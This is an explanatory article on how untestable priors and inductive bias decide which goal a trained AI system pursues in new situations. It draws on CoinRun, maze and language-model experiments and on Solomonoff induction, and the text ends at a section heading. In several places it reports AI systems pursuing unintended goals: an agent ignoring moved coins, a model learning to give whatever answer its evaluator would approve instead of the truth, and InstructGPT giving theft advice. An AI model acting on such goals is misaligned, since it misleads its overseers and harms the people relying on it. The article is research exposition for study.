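# How untestable assumptions in learned world models decide which goals an AI system pursues in new situations

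## How a prior settles what a learned goal means in a new situation

In machine learning, a prior is the weight that a learner gives to each hypothesis before it sees the data. Training data are finite and usually fit several hypotheses that disagree about other situations, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. The data alone therefore do not determine what a trained system will do in a situation unlike those it trained on. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one of the hypotheses that fit the data over the others. For some methods, a programmer writes the prior down. Most modern systems are neural networks, which are large collections of numbers that a training algorithm adjusts until the outputs are right. Nobody writes a prior for a neural network, but researchers can often describe its inductive bias as if it were one.

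The competing hypotheses may concern goals, because the behaviour a system learns through reinforcement learning (trial and reward) may fit several goals equally well. Goal generalization concerns which goal the system pursues out of distribution, in kinds of situations that its training data did not contain. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) treats this as the problem of predicting, from an agent's training history, how it will behave in new environments. Safety researchers worry most about goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. For example, a robot that crosses an unfamiliar room skilfully and then does the wrong thing has misgeneralized, whereas a robot that falls over has only failed at the task. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral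 selection model* stresses that two systems can act alike throughout training and still behave very differently once in use, because different motives lay behind the same behaviour.

### An agent, a coin and a wall

A hypothetical agent plays a side-scrolling video game. Each episode starts it at the left end of a new level of pits and platforms, and it earns a reward when it touches a coin, which always lies at the foot of the right-hand wall. After a million episodes, the agent gets the coin nearly every time. It may have learned to seek coins, as its designers wanted, or it may have learned to run to the right-hand wall, where it touches the coin because the coin happens to be there. If the coin is instead on a ledge halfway along, a coin-seeker climbs up to it, while a wall-runner goes straight past. Researchers have run a similar experiment in a game named CoinRun.

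*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this predicament as goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are best for both. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another that departs badly from it elsewhere, and the training method may return any agent that performs optimally in training. The paper proves a lemma that the method may then return an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The lemma doesn't establish how often this happens. Real training methods are more likely to return some optimal agents than others, so how often the coin designers get an agent that runs to the wall depends on which agents their method favors.

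The agent's world model also matters. This is what the agent has learned about how its environment works, including the parts it does not observe. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) build a world model from an encoder, which infers a hidden state from past observations and actions, and a dynamics model, which predicts how that state changes under the next action. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require only that some simple function can read the state of the world off the network's internal activity. For example, the network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner might encode the robot's position on a floor plan, worked out from camera images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found agents that solved simple control tasks even though their internal predictions went wrong within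 a few steps, so a high score does not show that an agent's world model is accurate.

The screen may show only part of the level, with the coin out of sight. If an agent's goal is the coin and it has learned that coins are at right-hand walls, it will run right, just as an agent whose goal is the wall would. If the coin is on a ledge behind them, both agents will miss it, and an observer will conclude that both were seeking the wall. Training never tested the assumption about where coins are, so an untested assumption in the world model can look just like a wrong goal. A fair test of the goal has to place the coin where the agent can see it.

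### Bayes' rule with two goals

Treat the two goals as rival hypotheses about what earns reward: "reach the wall" and "reach the coin". Write D for the record of training, meaning the levels and the runs that earned reward in them. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis once the data are in:

P(wall | D) = P(D | wall) × P(wall) / P(D)

P(wall) is the prior. P(D | wall) is the likelihood, the probability of getting this record if the wall is what counts. The same rule holds for the coin, with the same P(D) underneath, so dividing one line by the other removes P(D) and leaves the odds form:

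P(wall | D) / P(coin | D) = [P(D | wall) / P(D | coin)] × [P(wall) / P(coin)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. As long as the coin is at the wall, reaching the wall and reaching the coin take the same run, so both goals give the record the same probability and the likelihood ratio is 1. More episodes of this kind can make the agent better at jumping pits and can make a hypothesis like "stay near the start" very unlikely, but they don't change the odds between the wall and the coin.

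In an example with invented numbers, the prior odds are 4 to 1 for the wall. In an informative episode, the coin sits on the ledge in plain view, and the run that earns reward climbs up to it. This has a probability of 0.9 under the coin hypothesis, allowing for a few errors in the record, and 0.1 under the wall hypothesis, because a run occasionally wanders onto the ledge on its way to the wall. The likelihood ratio is then 9 to 1 in favour of the coin.

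| Training so far | Odds | Probability of "reach the coin" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 for the wall | 20% |
| A million uninformative episodes | 4 to 1 for the wall | 20% |
| The same, plus one informative episode | 9 to 4 for the coin | 69% |
| The same, plus two informative episodes | 81 to 4 for the coin | 95% |

Two informative episodes are enough to reverse the odds, which a million uninformative ones could not do. The number needed depends on the prior. If the odds had started at 400 to 1 in favor of the wall, two informative episodes would have left the wall ahead by about 5 to 1, and it would have taken a third to reverse them. The multiplication also assumes that the episodes are independent once the goal is fixed, so replaying the same level does not add a second factor of 9.

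An ideal Bayesian learner would make full use of those two episodes. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm might barely change the agent in response to them, because it adjusts the agent to raise average reward, and a wall-runner that fails twice in a million episodes loses almost none. Informative episodes therefore have to be common enough, or weigh enough in training, to affect which goal the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls them "distinguishing levels". Designers using its approach need not know in advance what the rival goal is or which levels would expose it, but they must be able to train on such levels once identified, and the reward there must reliably favour the true goal. If no level available before deployment is distinguishing, some other assumption has to determine which goal the agent learns. Even many levels with moved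 coins would only separate the coin goal from the wall goal, since an agent that goes for anything yellow would pass the same test.

The odds form also applies to a person watching the finished agent to work out its goal. Footage of a million training episodes has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the watcher too, so a watcher who becomes sure that the agent wants coins got that confidence from their prior. The watcher's prior is separate from the agent's inductive bias, and the two may differ. Designers who think of the game as "the coin game" may find the coin hypothesis obvious, while the network learns to detect a large wall more easily than a small coin.

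### Networks described as if they had a prior

Nobody types "4 to 1" into a neural network. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, gave numbers of this sort a definite meaning for networks that sort inputs into classes. Before training starts, a network gets random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and with those values it already computes some function f from inputs to outputs. Draw the parameters afresh many times, and the share of draws that yield f is its prior, P(f). Then throw away every draw whose function gets any training example wrong. The likelihood is 1 for functions that fit all the data and 0 for the rest, so Bayes' rule shrinks to

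P(f | D) = P(f) / P(D) for every f that fits D, and 0 for every other f,

where P(D) is now the total prior weight of all the functions that fit. Among those functions P(f | D) is proportional to P(f), and any two of them keep the odds they had before training. This is the coin result again, with functions in place of goals.

Even in a toy problem, an enormous number of functions can fit the training data. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) trained networks on yes-or-no functions of seven binary variables, which have 128 possible inputs. Training on 64 of these inputs leaves the outputs for the other 64 undetermined, so about 2 × 10^19 functions match the training data perfectly. A learner that picked uniformly at random among those functions did no better than chance on the inputs it had not seen. To generalize at all, a learner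 needs to prefer some fitting functions over others. The no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory establish this point more generally.

Real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a relative of it, which adjusts the parameters step by step to lower the error, rather than drawing them at random. The 2020 study trained between ten thousand and a million networks for each set-up, and how often they arrived at a given function closely matched P(f | D), with smaller differences that depended on the training settings. That supports the formula as a first approximation. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, consider it "likely false" that training real networks literally samples from the Bayesian posterior. The literal claim holds in principle for a deliberately noisy variant of SGD, but only over unrealistically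 long runs. They endorse a looser version, in which the probability that training ends up in a given low-error region of parameter space is roughly proportional to that region's prior weight.

The formula also needs care because, after the fact, anyone can invent a prior that reproduces what a method did on a single dataset. The description is useful when one P(f), measured separately or fixed in advance, predicts what the method does on many datasets. Even then it describes behaviour, and the network need not contain a list of weighted hypotheses. In the simplest case, saying that a training method favours the wall by 4 to 1 means that if someone trained many networks on the coin game from different random starts, about four in five would run past a coin on a ledge. None of those networks need assign 80 per cent probability to anything. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*,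 an essay that combines selection by reward with "implicit priors" over an AI's possible motives, gives the same warning about its central term, "motivation". It uses the term for a model of inputs and outputs that helps to predict decisions, without claiming that any part of the network is structured like a motive.

With language models one can sometimes point to the prior. Developers often take a model that has learned to imitate a large body of text and fine-tune it (train it further) for reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the original. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible outcome of this procedure is

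π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the original model gives to a text x, r(x) is the reward for that text, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The original model acts as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Two replies that earn the same reward have equal exponential factors, so if the original model favoured one by 4 to 1, the ideal fine-tuned model does too. Anyone who has the original model can query this prior directly, but it is a prior over texts, and working out what it implies about goals takes a further inference.

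### What "unexaminable" can mean

People who say that nobody can examine a system's prior may mean any of three things.

Calling an assumption untestable may mean that the training data do not test it. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one object per maze and then offered them pairs of objects. They note that the training objective does not constrain which of the two an agent should choose. New data can often fix this, as moving the coin does, but not always. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's accurate labels. It may learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. These give different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to spot. Such code exists and would show which one the model learned, but nobody can label it correctly.

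They may also mean that no argument can justify the prior without relying on another assumption of the same kind. Someone might defend 4 to 1 for the wall by saying that in most games progress means going right. But coins are also worth having in most games, so they would need a reason to think this game resembles the others in the first respect and not the second. Any such reason depends on a view about which resemblances matter, and that view is itself a prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reports that the established view among Bayesians is that rationality governs how degrees of belief fit together and how they change with evidence, but not where they start.

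Or they may mean that nobody can identify the prior by inspecting the system. The coin agent's parameters are numbers, with no labels to show which ones, if any, relate to the wall. Friedl and colleagues note that an uninterpretable system's beliefs may be hidden from its developers, who then cannot reward it directly for reporting them honestly.

A prior can be unexaminable in one of these ways but not another. A programmer could write "wall 4, coin 1" at the top of a program, where anyone can read it, but a million uninformative episodes would still leave it untested. Training a network on levels with coins scattered all over them tests its preference between coin and wall thoroughly, but its parameters remain just as hard to read. Better tools for inspecting networks would make a prior more legible but would not help justify it. For justification, the most anyone can do is state the assumption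 openly and see what follows from a different one.

An auditor of a prior must find the goals that fit the training data equally well and the situations where those goals would lead to different actions. They must then determine which goal the system pursues in those situations by testing its behaviour, inspecting its internals or studying its training data. They must also state which assumptions their conclusion depends on, and which of those no available evidence could overturn.

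## List the goals that the training data cannot tell apart

An audit starts with a written list of the rival goals that would have earned the same reward in training, each paired with a situation where it would lead to different behavior from the intended goal. A rival can be stricter than the intended goal and still belong on the list. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines a level as giving no signal against a rival if every policy that is best for the rival is also best for the intended goal, even if some policies that are best for the intended goal are not best for the rival. For example, an agent that seeks the coin but avoids blue platforms still collects every reward as long as each level has another route to the coin.

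Goals whose pursuit loses a little reward also belong on the list. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops improving an agent once its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. The same paper proves that if no more than 1% of levels distinguish a rival goal from the intended one, an agent can pursue the rival goal on every level and still finish within that margin.

### What happened when the coin moved

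*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, which has the same layout as the hypothetical coin game, to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated CoinRun levels, with the coin always beside the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned to handle unfamiliar terrain, but no training level had separated the coin from the end of the level.

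A raw score can hide which goal an agent learned, because an agent running right often bumps into a coin on the way. In a later run of the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference came from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, checked more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had been hitting coins by accident.

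Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much better at pursuing it, and that randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues found that scattering coins over only the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to seek coins anywhere. Such small changes aren't always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested three maze games and found that ordinary training needed separating levels to make up about 10% of the training levels in two games and 1% in the third.

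"Reach the end" could mean either "keep moving right" or "go to the wall". To separate these two goals, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and went through it every time. Agents of this type have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each position. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. An auditor looking only at the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

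Sometimes the designers have not decided what they want. In a maze experiment by the same team, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant "lines" rather than "yellow things", and writing down both goals makes them decide which one they meant.

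### A language model that asked too many questions

Shah and colleagues found a similar ambiguity without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer always asked the user for both values before answering. The examples fit at least three rules: ask for every unknown, ask exactly two questions, or ask at least one question.

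The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns. Gopher handled one and three correctly, which rules out "ask exactly two questions". With no unknowns, it asked things like "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables. Only this case separates "ask for every unknown" from "ask at least one question", and a tester could easily leave it out because it looks too simple for the model to get wrong.

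An auditor should also check that the training feedback rewarded what the designers think it did. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to "be informative" from harmless questions and applied that goal to harmful ones. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. In that case the fault was in the reward, because the model was pursuing the goal it had been rewarded for.

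### Testable now, testable later, never testable

Each rival goal on the list needs a grade for how hard it is to distinguish from the intended goal. Some can be tested now, because someone could build a situation that distinguishes the two goals before deployment, but nobody has. Others can be tested only after deployment, when the world or the system's own actions produce a distinguishing situation that nobody could stage or thought to stage. The rest can never be tested, because every possible observation would be the same under either goal.

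The moved coin and the expression without unknowns were testable before deployment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that such tests can in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything and be free to design environments, and the agent must maximize its goal perfectly in all of them. Trained agents fall well short of perfect maximization. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent's past behaviour can reveal about its actions in new environments, even assuming that a world model guides the agent.

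Rival goals often escape testing before deployment because the difference between them depends on something that never changed during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. "Book a restaurant" and "book what Alice prefers" had always led to the same booking, but they differ once she wants a video call instead. Anyone who had thought of a pandemic could have simulated one, but countless other conditions also stay constant during training, including the absence of a major world war.

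An agent's growing skill can also create the situation that separates two goals. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. It learned as it went, with no resets. While it chopped badly, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both called for more chopping. Once it chopped well, it usually cleared the whole forest. That damage provided the evidence that separated the two goals, but the agent earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out for good.

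For any system trained on human feedback, the list should include "give the answer that the evaluator would approve". Friedl and colleagues show that their lemma about ambiguous training applies to this rival goal even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, as long as the evaluator would make some elsewhere. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and they follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every agent that is fully capable at the training objective will imitate the evaluator, because honest answers lose reward. In computer code, a fault too subtle for the evaluator to notice may come to light when the program crashes in use, but some faults never will.

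### A ship that nobody will hear from again

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible* describes two hypotheses that no observation could distinguish. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a photon sent into empty space eventually gets too far away to affect the sender again, even in principle. "The photon carries on" and "the photon vanishes at that point" will always predict the same observations. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, so any reason to favour one must come from the prior.

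Yudkowsky favours the hypothesis that the photon continues to exist, because the laws of physics that explain everything else already imply it. A vanishing photon needs an extra law. If the prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description, a 20-bit law makes the hypothesis about a million times less likely. He calls the continuing photon an "implied invisible" and contrasts it with an "additional invisible", such as an unseen dust speck that happens to stop the photon. Experiments support the laws only where people can observe, so applying them elsewhere relies on the preference for short descriptions.

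He then asks whether it is worth launching a spaceship purely for the sake of its passengers, who will found a colony so far away that no message from them can ever get back. Suppose the launch uses up 1 unit of value and a happy colony is worth 1,000. An altruistic agent should launch if it assigns more than a 0.1% probability to the colony existing after contact ends. It can study rockets and life support before the launch, but no observation can ever show whether people beyond reach go on existing, so that part of the probability has to come from its prior.

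An agent that cares about the passengers has to decide whether to pay for the launch, and its answer depends on what it believes about them, even though both hypotheses lead to the same experiences. One commenter on the essay saw no point in arguing for that reason, which is a consistent view for someone who cares only about their own experiences. The belief about the passengers is also meaningful. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky argues that people can refer to a ship beyond the horizon by tracing causes from the shipyard they saw, to the ship it built, to the ship's continued travel under familiar laws.

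Training cannot supply this prior by checking the outcome. Raters could reward the decision to launch, but they would be relying on their own prior about what happens next. The decision also doesn't reveal the agent's goal. An agent that is sure the colony will survive and values it at 10 will give up exactly as much for the launch as one that gives it a 1% chance and values it at 1,000. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes more generally that when an observer knows neither an agent's beliefs nor its goals, many combinations of the two could explain its actions.

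### One behaviour, many goals

A person's rationality and biases can trade off against goals, just as beliefs can. In *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong studied how to infer what people want when they don't always act in their own interest. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π completely, so further tests of behaviour can't distinguish between pairs that fit.

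"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

Suppose that Tom eats cake on weekdays and an apple on Sundays. All these descriptions fit his behaviour:

| Tom's planner | What Tom wants | What a helper should serve |
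|---|---|---|
| Takes cake when tired after work, otherwise chooses what he wants | Apples | Apples every day |
| Fully rational | Cake on weekdays, apples on Sundays | What he already eats |
| Fully anti-rational, always choosing what he wants least | Apples on weekdays, cake on Sundays | The reverse of what he eats |
| Follows his routine whatever he wants | Nothing in particular | Anything |
| Takes cake when tired, otherwise chooses what he wants least | Cake | Cake every day |

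Most people would pick the top row. The paper calls the next three rows degenerate pairs, which anyone can construct mechanically from the policy. The fully rational pair gives reward 1 to whatever Tom does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and its planner maximizes that reward. The fully anti-rational pair reverses the sign of the reward, and its planner minimizes it. The bottom row likewise reverses both parts of the sensible pair: what Tom wants and how his planner responds to it.

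Scientists often choose between hypotheses that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by K(p, R), the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short piece of code, so a program for any fitting pair is nearly a program for the policy:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

Turning the policy into a degenerate pair also takes only a short piece of code:

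K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

The degenerate pairs are therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both signs also takes little extra code, so the sensible pair and its opposite are nearly the same length. The constants depend on the programming language. A contrived language could make the sensible pair as short as a single symbol, so the result covers only "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined precisely.

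### Could the sensible pair be the simplest?

The proofs show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but not that the sensible pair is more complex. If Tom's brain works by having wants and planning around them, the shortest program for his behaviour may contain the sensible pair. A degenerate pair would then be that same program with something added. If the addition took 10 bits, a prior that halves with each bit would favour the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1.

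Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the sensible pair is longer, because human biases are intricate, people disagree about what counts as a bias, and nobody has found a simple way to infer what people want from their behaviour. The intricacy is weak evidence, since Tom's behaviour is intricate too and any program for it has to be long. The disagreement is better evidence. If people who know exactly what Tom does can still disagree about which of his choices are mistakes, a description that settles the matter may need information that his behaviour doesn't contain. But nobody has ruled out that the shortest program settles it anyway.

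The argument applies less well to physics than a critic might claim, because physicists can set up new initial conditions and see whether the same laws still hold, but nobody can give Tom a new reward function while leaving his planner unchanged. The critic would point out that physicists split the history of the universe into initial conditions and laws, when they could instead say that the universe started empty and that one enormous law lists everything that happened afterwards. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics, so the critic would say that the argument proves too much.

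The reply also does little to rule out the reversed pair. Its minus signs add only a few bits, and a programming language with "minimize" as a basic command could remove even that difference. It's also possible that the shortest program for a human brain contains no part corresponding to a reward function, in which case there would be no correct pair to find. The reply refutes the claim that simplicity is bound to fail, but gives little reason to expect it to succeed. Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and they accept that observation alone cannot supply these.

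Someone who only wants to predict Tom's meals can use any fitting pair, because they all make the same predictions. The choice matters when someone acts on the reward function, for example by building a helper for Tom. It would also matter if engineers improved an AI agent's planner. If the agent had been fully anti-rational, a better planner would make it avoid everything it used to seek.

### What a usable list looks like

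Each entry should name a rival, a situation that separates it from the intended goal, and what an agent with each goal would do there. A list covering the examples above might begin like this:

| Intended goal | Rival | Where they part | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Keep moving right | Coin on a ledge in plain view: climb or run past | Testable now |
| Ask for every unknown | Ask at least one question | No unknowns: answer or ask | Testable now |
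| Judge code correctly | Say what the evaluator would say | Faults the evaluator misses: report or approve | Often only after deployment |
| Serve what Tom wants | Serve the opposite | Nothing Tom does can separate them | Never testable by behaviour |

Rival goals can involve anything that was always near the reward, any feature that the rewarded object shares with others, any intermediate step toward the reward, or the process that gives the reward. Intermediate steps are easy to overlook. In another maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it had no use for half of them.

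No list can include every rival goal, because any goal has a rival that matches it until some future date and then differs. An auditor can therefore only claim to have covered a stated set of features and situations. Even within that set, the list may be too short, and the clearest sign of this is a test in which the system competently does something that no entry predicts. For example, someone who had listed only "get the coin" and "go to the wall" would have learned that a goal was missing when the agent walked through the wall.

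Auditors can also search for separating situations without first naming a rival goal. The method in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* looks for levels where the agent earns much less than the best possible policy would. If the agent plays such a level skilfully and no goal on the list explains the shortfall, the list is incomplete. The search covers only levels that the generator can produce. When separating levels were very rare among the available levels, the weaker versions of the method mostly failed to find them.

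Two auditors can also write lists separately and compare them. If each finds 20 rival goals and only 5 appear on both lists, they have found 35 in all, and a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 20 / 5 = 80. The estimate assumes that the auditors work independently and that all rivals are equally easy to think of. Both will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true number is probably higher.

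## Decide what standard a prior can be held to

Once an auditor has listed the goals that fit the training data equally well, choosing among them requires a criterion other than the data. The usual candidate is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. Before holding a learner to that rule, an auditor needs to know whether anyone can justify it.

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can deduce that the future will resemble the past, because supposing otherwise involves no contradiction. Anyone who replies that such reasoning has always worked is already assuming the resemblance. Similar circular reasoning would support the opposite policy. Schurz (2024), in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, recalls an old example in which people who bet against every past pattern have kept losing, so by their own rule they should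 expect to win next time. In the twentieth century, Nelson Goodman added that the future can resemble the past in incompatible ways. An emerald is "grue" if someone first examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first examined after that date can't be both. Chen (2022), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, gives a physical counterpart in which force equals mass times acceleration until some moment, after which a complicated polynomial in the mass replaces the mass. If that moment lies in the future, every experiment so far fits both this split law and the ordinary one. Requiring nature to be "uniform" doesn't exclude the split law, because it can also be written as a single formula that covers all times.

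Hume's circle may be avoidable. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, 2022) reports the philosopher Elliott Sober's objection that every inductive inference rests on some assumption, but not necessarily the same one, just as everyone has a mother but nobody is everyone's mother. An inference about emeralds can draw on geology, and geology on something else. This replaces the circle with a regress, since each assumption needs support from another inference that has its own assumptions.

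### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the problem in a form that needs only counting. Consider functions that give one of k outputs for each of n inputs, and suppose a learner has seen the correct outputs for m of the inputs. A function that fits can take any of k values on each of the other n − m inputs, so the number that fit is

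k^(n−m)

Fixing the output at one unseen input leaves n − m − 1 inputs free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions produce that output. This number is the same for every possible output, so exactly 1/k of the fitting functions produce each one. This is a simple no-free-lunch theorem. A learner that starts with equal weight on every function will give each output probability 1/k at every unseen input, however many examples it has seen.

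In the paper's example, inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19 (after 18 the count returns to 0). The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and for each possible output at 0 exactly 19^15 of them produce it. Most people would guess f1(x) = x. But this cubic fits equally well:

f2(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (modulo 19)

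| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 (seen) | 8 (seen) | 11 (seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| f2 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

Because 19 is prime, the added product is zero only at the three inputs the learner saw, so the two functions disagree at the other 16.

The small number of straight lines is not enough to justify preferring f1 to f2. Statistical learning theory confirms that a small class leaves less room to fit the data by luck, and there are only 361 straight lines here. But there are also 361 functions that consist of x³ − 4x² plus a straight line, and f2 is one of them. That class looks rigged because somebody built it after seeing the data. The complaint is fair, but it relies on knowing which classes are natural, and we can't learn that from a class's size. If f2 is the true function, the rigged class works and the straight lines fail. A general preference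 for low-degree polynomials would also fail badly on a function that most people find simple, such as 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest.

Holding some data back for testing does not help by itself. Suppose a learner randomly draws functions that fit its training data until one also passes a test on held-out inputs. That function is still random on every input outside the training and test sets.

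The count shows that any method that beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others. It doesn't show that all functions are equally likely, so treating it as a probability means adopting a uniform prior over functions. That prior is also a commitment, and a drastic one, because it makes learning from experience impossible, as Schurz notes of a uniform prior over sequences of events.

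### Why past success cannot supply the bias

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the count also applies when we try to learn from experience which functions to expect. There are 19^19 functions on the 19 points, so we can number them. A series of problems is then itself a function, which assigns to each position in the series the number of the function found there. After any number of completely solved problems, even a hundred with straight-line answers, each of the 19^19 functions comes next in exactly the same share of the series that fit those solutions.

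A toy model of evolution illustrates this. In an infinite population of creatures, every possible function on the 19 points is equally common. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that input unchanged. After three days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly, yet when day four brings a new input, only 1 in 19 survives, the same share as on day one. Selection here works exactly like Bayes' rule with a uniform prior. If simple functions had been more common at the start, as they might be when molecules form simple computing arrangements more often than complicated ones, selection would have produced creatures that generalize.

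This limits what anyone can claim from a training method's record. If a type of network has generalized as its designers hoped on fifty tasks, that is good evidence about the next task if we assume that it resembles the others in relevant ways. An auditor can write that assumption down and argue about it, but adding another fifty tasks doesn't remove the need for it.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that seems to escape the choice of bias by considering every hypothesis a computer could express. The method starts from a mixture. Take a list of predictors, each of which gives a probability μ_i(x) to every finite sequence x of zeros and ones. Give each a positive weight w(i), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and predict with the weighted sum

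ξ(x) = w(1)μ_1(x) + w(2)μ_2(x) + …

To measure performance, charge a predictor −log p for each outcome to which it gave probability p. With logarithms to base 2, the charge is in bits, and a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit. Regret is the amount by which one predictor's total charge exceeds another's. The sum ξ(x) includes the term w(i)μ_i(x), so it can't be smaller than that term. Taking logarithms gives

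regret of ξ against predictor i ≤ −log w(i)

The bound holds on every sequence, of any length, with no assumption about where the sequence came from. If a predictor has weight 2^−20, the mixture's total log loss over the whole sequence will never exceed that predictor's by more than 20 bits, which is the loss from guessing 20 fair coin flips.

Solomonoff's list contains every program for a universal computer, a machine that can imitate any other. One way to set the weights is to feed the machine coin flips in place of a program. The predictor's probability for x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x. A given program of L bits turns up with probability 2^−L, so shorter programs carry more weight. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter conclude in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that the list contains a program that does well in any given environment,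 so good performance needs no assumptions specific to the problem. That holds only for environments that a computer could generate. Sterkenburg counts this restriction as an inductive assumption, though a very broad one, and finds it hard to evaluate.

Description length depends on the language, and so does Solomonoff's prior. The standard defence is the invariance theorem. If K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on machine U, then for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

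K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x

Here c is the length of an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. For two fixed machines, the constant matters less as the sequence grows, because the difference per symbol shrinks towards zero. But an auditor usually has a particular finite dataset, and Sterkenburg stresses that if one fixes the sequence first and chooses the machines afterwards, the difference can be any size.

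In the 19-point example, a language could have a one-symbol command for the cubic f2 and express f1 only by a long correction to it. In that language f2 is the simpler function, so Occam's razor favours predicting 9 for input 0. The three observations contain only about 13 bits, so even with a 100-bit interpreter, the answer can depend on the choice of language. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that universal priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over sequences of any chosen finite length. They also point out that every prior is a simplicity preference in some language, since some code always gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the prior favours. A claim that one goal is simpler than another is therefore incomplete without a specified language.

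### A sequence that defeats any given program

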